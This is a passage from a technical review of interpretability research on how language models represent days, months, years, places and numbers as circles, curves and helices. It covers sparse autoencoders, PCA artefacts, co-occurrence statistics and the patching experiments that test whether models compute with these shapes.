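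Chris Olah, in the Anthropic notes, and Engels and colleagues agree that such a sum is still linear. It is less clear whether the days are one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features that happen to share a plane. A token rarely refers to more than one day, and the activations for each day spread outwards in their own direction. Seven directions, with one active at a time, describe those points as well as an angle and a radius do, but they don't explain the order of the days. Scherlis adds that if directions overlap only for lack of room, their cosine similarities should be meaningless. Apollo Research thinks the arrangement is probably important for the model's computation, but says that the field lacks good concepts for it. The eventual explanation might be a collection of special cases, an addition to the theory of superposition or a new theory.

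The circle would clearly be the better description if later layers used the angle itself, or if positions on the circle between two days were meaningful. Engels and colleagues report some evidence of both. They also considered a computational definition of reducibility, under which a subspace is reducible if the model could process its parts separately and reach the same answer. They did not use this as their main definition because it needs a specific set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search.

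### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a curved feature. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the flat space containing the manifold and reconstructs every point on it. In tiling, different directions cover different parts of the manifold. A tiled manifold is shattered if the directions for different regions hardly overlap, and diluted if many redundant directions are active together.

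When SAE directions tile a circle, rotating the whole set gives an equally good tiling. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different directions. The circle's curvature could also explain why steering with a single SAE direction works poorly, since moving an activation in a straight line takes it off the curve.

To test which of these happens, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, including days, colours, temperatures and years, they added SAE directions one at a time, most useful first, until the reconstruction stopped improving. This took far more directions than the manifold's flat subspace has dimensions. None of the SAE types achieved compact capture, and they classify the result as dilution.

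The individual directions still had recognisable roles. Some of the directions for years followed the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others followed the decade. The directions for days of the week favoured particular days, and the type of SAE affected how they divided the space. Inspecting only the direction for years ending in 7 would not reveal that it was part of a curve covering a whole century.

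Bhalla and colleagues also tested cosine similarity, the basis of the original weekday search, as a way of grouping directions. They took the top three SAE directions for each of three manifolds (days, colours and temperature) and checked whether five measures of similarity could recover the groups. Cosine similarity failed. The two clearest successes were the probability that one direction is active given that another is, and the couplings $J_{ij}$ in an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

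$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is $+1$ if direction $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. A positive coupling means two directions tend to be active together, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Strong negative couplings can therefore reveal a group of directions that each cover a different part of a manifold.

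This test is difficult for cosine similarity. Three directions spread evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine of $-0.5$, ignoring any intensity component they share. The method used for Mistral linked each direction to its nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, so a chain of intermediate directions could connect the ring even when distant directions were dissimilar. Seven evenly spaced directions would stay linked, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, but five would not, since the cosine falls to 0.31. The original search may therefore have missed circles that an SAE covers with only a few directions.

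Bhalla and colleagues used Ising couplings to search without labels and recovered temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a new curve that seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present the method as a source of hypotheses and as a workaround until SAEs can handle curved features directly.

Tiling could also make larger SAEs less useful. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the SAE as having a fixed budget of $N$ directions to divide among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ directions, the best division minimises

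$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i$ is the remaining error on that feature, including the sparsity penalty. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one direction, but a manifold can keep absorbing them for small gains. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the error on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

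$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

because common manifolds take up most of the new directions. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million directions discovered just 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real features. SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions kept improving very slowly ($\beta$ of about 0.05) as directions were added, up to at least 10,000. When the distance from the centre also varied, they stopped improving at roughly two directions per dimension, one for each sign. The weekday feature does vary in intensity, so it may be harmless in this respect. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the worrying scenario. They also checked SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model and did not find the many nearly parallel directions that heavy tiling of a simple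 curve would produce.

They leave the question open, partly because $\alpha$ is uncertain. One of their estimates, 0.5 to 0.7, comes from how often directions in the Gemma SAEs are active, but the slopes they report would make $\alpha$ negative in their formula. The dilution in Llama shows that SAEs use more directions than necessary for a manifold, but not that manifolds take up most of the dictionary.

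### Searching with labels

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, labelled examples make the search easier. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare candidate shapes directly. For a circle of dates, they scale the year to run from 0 to 1 and set the ideal distance between dates $y_i$ and $y_j$ to

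$$d_{ij} = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|,$$

which is the straight-line distance between them on a circle of radius 1. They place the dates at those distances and fit a linear map $W$ from activations to the resulting positions. They then measure the error, called stress, on examples not used for fitting:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

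Repeating this with distances for a line, a semicircle or separate clusters shows which shape fits best.

The prompts described three people and ended with a question about them, such as who took a bus first. The main comparison covered instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers also tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Dates formed a circle. Durations and frequencies formed a line with logarithmic spacing, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and several months. The researchers warn that their labels were also spaced logarithmically, which might have produced this result. Historical events of the 20th century formed a semicircle, and cities around the world formed a sphere. When the same date sentences ended with a question about seasons, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of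 a circle.

These shapes were mostly the same across model families and sizes. In the versions of Llama and Gemma without instruction tuning, a circle fitted historical events slightly better than a semicircle did, but neither fitted well. Even in the clearer cases, the margins between shapes were often small. For dates in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the stress was about 0.10 for a circle, 0.12 for a semicircle, 0.16 for a line and 0.63 for clusters. In cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three. Resampling the data 500 times then identified a clear best shape for every task except a two-category one, which almost any shape fits equally well. But resampling the same prompts many times can make a tiny difference statistically significant without adding new evidence.

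Shuffling the labels shows more clearly how much structure there is. For dates in Qwen, shuffling raised the stress from about 0.05 to 0.43. For times of day it raised the stress only from 0.35 to 0.38, so the evidence for a clock-like circle at the end of those prompts is very weak. The comparison between shapes also seems to favour circles, since their stress with shuffled labels was roughly 0.37 to 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for logarithmic lines. Those figures come from different tasks, but it would be fairer to compare each shape with its own shuffled score.

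Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does not choose a shape in advance. An ordinary linear probe for release dates tries to predict the year $z$ from the activation $x$. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which smooth functions of the year are easiest to predict, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i)-w\cdot x_i-b\big)^2$$

plus penalties for large weights and for functions that bend too sharply. It requires each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ in activation space that goes with each function $f_k$, and the manifold is then

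$$\hat\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z).$$

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. Release dates formed a curve, and places formed a bent sheet. The best-predicted function of time was close to the year itself, but others approximately separated the decades. For places, many of the functions picked out individual states. An ordinary probe for year, latitude or longitude would miss this additional structure. The method needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for a large model, and Modell tested it on only one model.

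| Concept | Reported shape | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | circle | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | Engels and colleagues; Bhalla and colleagues |
| Months and dates | circle | GPT-2, Mistral, Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Engels and colleagues; Tiblias and colleagues |
| Seasons | clusters | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Tiblias and colleagues |
| Durations and frequencies | logarithmic line | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Tiblias and colleagues |
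| Colours | bowl-shaped surface with hue around it | Llama 3.1 8B | Bhalla and colleagues |
| World cities | sphere | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Tiblias and colleagues |
| US places | bent sheet | Llama 2 7B | Modell |

Years are harder to classify. Engels and colleagues describe the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 as a circle, but Tiblias and colleagues describe the same result as a U-shape. The semicircle for historical events and Modell's curve for release dates also suggest an open, bent line, which makes more sense for a quantity that does not repeat. Persistent homology could test whether GPT-2's years close into a ring, although it can miss a narrow gap between 1999 and 1900.

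## Why circles and curves arise from the statistics of text

GPT-2, Mistral and Llama come from different companies, but all three arrange the weekdays in the same ring. They learned from text by people who use the same calendar, and simple counts of which words occur together in that text explain much of the ring. A ring could also arise by chance, so this section considers that possibility first.

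### Why order matters more than roundness

Suppose a model's vectors for the seven days of the week are all equally far apart, so they contain no information about the order of the days. The seven points form a regular simplex, the six-dimensional counterpart of a triangle or tetrahedron. For every possible order of the days, some two-dimensional projection of this simplex places them in that order around a regular heptagon. A circular projection is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the calendar.

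The calendar order is much better evidence, since it is only one of 360 possible circular orders for the days and one of about 20 million for the months.

This argument fails if the researcher uses the known order of the days to choose the plane. A linear map can send seven points in general position to any seven places in a plane, so a probe trained to put the days in calendar order will succeed even if the model has no such order. It will also succeed on new sentences, because the days' representations there are close to the same seven points. A fairer test is to leave out one day during training and check whether the probe places it between its neighbours.

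### How a circle follows from similarity

Suppose that each day's vector has length 1, and that the similarity of two days (the dot product of their vectors) depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Write $s_d$ for the similarity at distance $d$. Each row of the seven-by-seven table of similarities is then the row above shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

PCA needs only this table. Its components come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of seven numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. For a circulant matrix, these lists are waves. Number the days $j = 0, \dots, 6$ and take the wave $\cos(2\pi kj/7)$, which goes through $k$ full cycles in a week. When the matrix acts on it, the two days at distance $d$ from day $j$ together contribute

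$$s_d\left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(j+d)}{7} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi k(j-d)}{7}\right] = 2s_d\cos\tfrac{2\pi kd}{7}\,\cos\tfrac{2\pi kj}{7}.$$

The last factor is the original wave, so the matrix only rescales it, by

$$\lambda_k = s_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{3}s_d\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{7}.$$

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. A cosine and a sine of equal amplitude are the two coordinates of a point on a circle, which produces the ring.

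If the similarities at distances 0 to 3 are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the constant wave ($k=0$) has eigenvalue 3.60. Centring the data removes this wave and leaves three pairs of waves.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue (twice each) | Share of variance | Order around the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 60.6% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.39 | 22.7% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
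| 3 | 0.28 | 16.7% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

All three pairs place the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, but only the first puts them in calendar order. It comes first because neighbouring days are the most alike, which gives the largest eigenvalue to the wave that changes least from one day to the next. If neighbouring days had similarity 0.3, days two apart 0.6 and days three apart 0.4, the pair with the largest eigenvalue would put them in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. If all different days had the same similarity, say 0.4, the six remaining eigenvalues would all equal 0.6, so no order would have an advantage and noise would determine which plane PCA returned.

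Physicists use the same mathematics for lattices that look the same from every site. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects the eigenvalues for these lattices to a Fourier transform. Weekdays are only roughly symmetric. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports angles of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 51.4 degrees in a regular heptagon.

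### Years, votes and horseshoes

Years do not wrap around, so their similarity table is not circulant. PCA still produces waves, but they need not complete a whole number of cycles. The first component rises or falls steadily from one end of the sequence to the other. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse, and later components oscillate faster. Plotting the first two against each other gives an arc.

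A random walk in very many dimensions shows how little structure this takes. Each step goes in a new direction, nearly at right angles to all the earlier ones. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that after $t$ of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\frac{\pi kt}{n},$$

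and that this component holds a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first two therefore hold 61% and 15%. Since $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2x - 1$, the plot of one against the other is exactly a parabola. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. A random walk is therefore a useful null model for any smooth curve in a PCA plot, including plots of a network's weights during training, which were their reason for studying it.

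The curve has to bend because the distances do not add up as they would on a straight line. On a line, points three steps apart are three times as far apart as neighbours, but with the similarities in the weekday example they are only about 1.3 times as far apart. Points far apart in the sequence are all about equally dissimilar, which is impossible on a straight line.

Researchers in other fields saw this effect decades ago. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes it as a linear gradient that appears as a curve, and distinguishes the horseshoe, whose ends bend towards each other, from the more open arch. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) describe the effect in archaeology, psychology and ecology, and analyse an example from politics. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members of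 the 2005 US House of Representatives by how often the two disagreed in 669 votes. They then compressed the larger distances, because they trusted the small ones more. The resulting three-dimensional map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

Their explanation needs only one variable, political position from left to right. They prove that equally spaced points on a line produce horseshoes once large distances are compressed in this way, whereas exact distances would recover the line. The match with the real votes was rough. For example, the most extreme members appeared slightly inward from the tips of the curves.

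Researchers can easily mistake such waves for discoveries. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) warn that genetic similarity between neighbouring populations is enough to create periodic patterns on maps, which can obscure the signs of real migrations. In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* shows that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, produce oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, call these components hallucinations. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case, in which many neurons follow the same bell-shaped signal with slightly different delays. The second component then resembles the rate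 of change of the first, although there is only one signal.

If the second component of a language model's vectors for years is a smooth function of the year, the bend in their arrangement only reflects how similarity falls with time. But if songs and battles from the same year consistently differ along that component, there is a second variable. Either way, the bend is part of the real arrangement of the vectors and may be useful. If the vectors lay on a straight line, a linear probe could recover only the year, or a multiple of it. When they lie on a curve through several dimensions, it can also pick out individual decades, as Modell found in Llama 2.

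The horseshoe can also make GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999 look like a closed ring. Its ends can appear close together in a plot even when 1900 and 1999 are far apart in the full space, so checking for a ring requires measuring the distance between them in the full space.

### Counting which words occur together

So far the similarities have been assumptions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured where they might come from. They counted how often pairs of words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words and 2.72 billion words of text. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of the pair and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are those of the separate words, their measure of association is

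$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The association between two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. For two months, it depended mainly on the time between them, so January and March were about as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and it makes the table of associations between months nearly circulant.

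The link from counts to vectors is firmest for word embedding models such as word2vec, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Earlier work showed that these models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of $M$. With translation symmetry, the eigenvectors for the months must be sines and cosines, so the months must form a ring. The association between months fell roughly exponentially with the time between them, which also fixes the size of each wave. The wave with $n$ cycles per year has amplitude

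$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades. Slower waves are always larger, but by this formula the second wave has at least a quarter of the variance of the first. The ring therefore cannot be flat. It should bend up and down twice on the way round, like the edge of a saddle-shaped crisp, and Karkada and colleagues found this shape in the month vectors.

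For an open sequence with exponential decay, the theory gives a bent curve with ripples. It also explains why linear probes can read off a year. The year is a straight ramp, which a sum of waves can approximate with a squared error that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components.

They compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In both, the months formed a ring and the years 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. No simple formula applies to the states because they are unevenly spaced. But a model based only on the distances between them gave similar slow waves across the map. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves in the word embeddings better than their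 absolute sizes.

The agreement for years is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any similarity that decreases as years get further apart produces an arc, with faster waves in later components. Gemma also processes years digit by digit. The researchers found that 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because they share their last two digits, and the shared first digits of years like 1935 and 1936 could likewise help put the years in order. The word embeddings don't have this problem because they treat each year as a single word.

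There were some exceptions to these patterns. "May" is also a verb, which displaced its embedding, so the researchers left it out when choosing the axes. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" resolved the ambiguity, and the ring became rounder from layer to layer. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover. For the states, Gemma's largest component separated one-token names from two-token names such as New York, and the researchers set it aside.

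### The months without each other

The months form a ring in the correct order even when the associations between them are removed. Karkada and colleagues showed this by replacing the count for every pair of months with the value expected by chance, so that $M$ was zero for these pairs, and computing new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

The information came from how often each month occurs near other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern, so two months that occur near the same seasonal words end up with similar vectors. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the ring, even though the table still held no information about pairs of months. Adding the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order.

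The researchers explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words occur. In their model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the pairs of months fill only 144 cells of the table, so erasing those cells makes little difference if the vocabulary is large. The ring does depend on compression. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, the dot products between months would, in the simplest version of the theory, reproduce the zeros in the erased cells.

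The explanation for word embeddings is unusually strong because it is supported by a proof, a match with measured counts, and interventions. For language models, only the match supports it, because all the interventions were on word embeddings and the proof does not cover transformers, whose vectors depend on context. A direct test would train language models on text with an altered calendar and check whether the ring changes as predicted.

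### Distance along the curve

If similarity levels off for distant points, the straight-line distance between two vectors is a poor guide to the time between two years. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose measuring along the curve. Let $v$ and $w$ be vectors of length 1 for two nearby values of a concept, separated by a distance $d$ on the concept's own scale. They assume that the cosine similarity of $v$ and $w$ is a smooth function $g(d^2)$ that decreases from 1. Then

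$$\|v-w\|^2 = 2-2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

so a short step along the curve is proportional to the step in the concept. Adding up many short steps gives a length along the whole curve that is also proportional to the distance in the concept, with a factor of $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. It makes no difference how the curve bends on the way.

To test this, they linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between vectors through these links. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text embedding model, route length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but there was weaker evidence that distances along the loop matched those on the wheel.

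Years in GPT-2 small were in almost perfect order along their curve (rank correlation above 0.99), but the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them, as recent years were further apart. Replacing each year with $\ln(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is GPT-2's release year, raised the correlation between the two sets of distances to 0.99. On this scale, the gap from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the gap from 1900 to 1909. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so it needs testing on another model, ideally one with a different release date. If it holds up, translation symmetry is only approximate for years, because the same number of years would correspond to a larger distance in the 1990s than in the 1900s.

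The two theories also conflict mathematically. Under the exponential decay that Karkada and colleagues fitted, the squared distance between nearby vectors is proportional to $d$, as in a random walk, rather than $d^2$. The length of such a curve grows without limit as it is sampled more finely, so it cannot measure anything. Twelve months or a hundred years cannot be sampled more finely, so both theories can fit them. Modell and colleagues also found that they usually had to discard all but the first few components to get a good match, which removes the fast waves that cause the extra length.

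When replotted in three dimensions, the weekday and month rings from Mistral both bend substantially out of the plane. The second wave would produce this bend, which the usual view from above hides.

### Circles from correlations and circles from a task

When the directions of features overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interference can be helpful when the features tend to occur together. Without such co-occurrence, interference would seem to favour the arrangement with the least overlap, so superposition alone does not explain the order of features around the ring.

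In one study, researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress and rebuild these lists. January occurred with December and February more often than with August. PCA on the twelve month columns of the original data gave a ring, and the network's vectors for the months also formed one. The network's vector for "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, as in a list of months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

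The ring formed because the network had few dimensions. As the researchers added more, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the ring disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order up to a larger number of dimensions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, made the network more likely to share directions between related words. Language models are usually trained with weight decay and have far more features than dimensions, so the same pressures plausibly apply to them.

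Some rings have a different origin. In modular addition, every pair of numbers occurs equally often, so there are no correlations to copy, and the network forms circles because sines and cosines help it to add. Prieto and colleagues built a similar case with 1,000 US cities. They trained a network to output, for example, that Seattle is north-west of Denver, and showed it each pair only once. The network learned a map, and a linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the positions of the others with $R^2 = 0.98$. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the two directions that held the map, and to 22% when they removed those two directions.

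A plot of a ring does not show whether the network needs it for its task or inherited it from word counts. The weekday and month rings in language models are real, but the statistics of text are enough to predict them, so they are poor evidence of how a model calculates with dates. Months also form a ring in word embeddings, which are tables of fixed vectors with no later layers to do any arithmetic.

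## Whether the network computes with the shape

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a ring but cannot do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting day and every interval from one to seven days. It got 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing. It also got 10 of 144 similar questions about months right. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. These two models have the ring and can do the arithmetic, but they may not use the ring to do it. To find out, researchers have to change the ring inside the model and see how this affects the answer.

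### Interchange interventions

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain plane in the activation at the last token holds the starting month. The researcher runs a model on "six months after October" and on "two months after April", then copies only that plane's part of the activation from the October run into the April run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer becomes December, which is two months after October. This is an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which a hypothesis predicts the new answer. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the swap changes the activation $h$ to

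$$h + RR^\top(h' - h),$$

where $h'$ is the activation from the other run.

The subspace can come from PCA or a probe. Another method, distributed alignment search, keeps the model fixed and trains $R$ until the swaps produce the predicted answers. This can find subspaces that PCA misses, but can also overfit. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained a direction on 16 examples. It worked on all 16 but on only 69% of new examples. They therefore used 128 examples, and their main direction worked on 94% of new ones.

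A successful swap shows that changing the activations within the subspace is enough to change the answer. The model may still have other routes to the same answer, and the swap does not identify the operation the model then applies to those activations, since different operations could produce the same change.

### Days and months

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that maps the five leading principal components of the activation at the starting day's token to that day's place on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's angle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, because the model might otherwise have recovered Monday from a copy stored outside the circle's plane. They compared the logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, of the old and new answers. In early layers, changing the circle shifted the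 answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt, and usually more than copying all five components did. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

This is good evidence that two dimensions can encode the day of the week. It is weaker evidence that the circular order matters, because the researchers fitted the probe to calendar positions, and the probe could probably have fitted a scrambled order almost as well. The plane from the SAE search is a better test, since that search did not use the calendar. In layer 8 of Mistral, changing the day within the SAE plane gave the new answer an average lead of 2.01 logits over the old one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted probe gave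 no lead.

If a model reads the starting day from a ring, it might add two days by turning the ring two-sevenths of a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the models that Engels and colleagues used. For intervals of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock. Most errors came when the answer went past the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

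Distributed alignment search located the calculation at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer almost every time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the final answer worked instead. The researchers trained separate subspaces for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, and found the same layer each time.

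If layer 18 computed the answer by rotating a ring of days or months, the answer should lie on such a ring immediately after that layer. Circular probes found the starting days and months on rings at their own tokens throughout the model, but could not reliably find the answers on a ring at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

What the model has at layer 18 is an ordinary sum. Asked for six months after August, it computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and later turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching in both directions:

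- They copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered "February". Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model is right without any patching.
- They copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered "14" or, oddly, "114". Counting both as correct, this worked in over 60% of cases, and it never made a month more likely.

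The second experiment also showed that the model represents totals of 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both lead to March. On month questions the model normally gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct total 63% of the time. Many of the model's calendar mistakes therefore arise after the addition, when it converts the total back into a month.

The model does use circles to compute the sum, but their periods come from the decimal system. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from a company involved in the research, describes the sum as several small problems solved in parallel. For $6+8$, the circle of period 2 gives an even number, and the circles of periods 5 and 10 both give 4. These three circles determine only the last digit, so they cannot distinguish 4 from 14 or 24. The model needs longer periods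 to tell these numbers apart, and Feucht and colleagues also found periods of 20, 50 and 100.

Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, which form separate groups for the different periods. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers that it computes from the activation. On the calendar tasks, in about 17 of the 28, one number depends on the starting item and the other on the interval. Adding two angles using sines and cosines requires such products.

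Both studies can be right because they looked at different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the input. Replacing January with April on the month ring changes $1+2$ to $4+2$, which changes the answer even if the model does not add by rotating the ring. Feucht and colleagues studied the addition itself, but only in Llama 3.1 8B and only for forward intervals, so Mistral may work differently. They also did not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

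The steering experiment is less convincing than the patching. The researchers trained probes on ordinary addition to read the sine and cosine for each period, then used the same directions to set the total in calendar questions. The answers changed to the intended days, months and hours, but the researchers had enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. The result shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their normal strength. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the features alone may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete".

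### Number helices

Researchers had already found periodic components in the way language models represent numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that MLPs use long periods to approximate the size of a sum, while attention uses short ones for properties such as whether it is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these components into one shape. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ from 0 to 99 as

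$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. With a single period, this is an ordinary helix, which circles while it moves along a line. With four, it is a helix only in a loose sense. For whole numbers the sine of period 2 is always zero, so that "circle" is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

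To test the fit, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The helix, the PCA version and the polynomial all use nine components.

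| Task | Whole activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of the information the model uses for addition and subtraction. Leaving out its straight component made little difference to addition (6.83 instead of 7.21), so addition depends mostly on the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. PCA did better than the helix on the other three tasks in the table, which suggests that number representations contain structure the helix misses.

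Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add by the clock method, which adds the two numbers' angles. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for $a+b$ compelling evidence for the clock method, but any method that encodes its result in the same way, including the pizza method, would produce that helix. They acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and that the helix for $a+b$ has a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models tested. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama partly fill this gap.

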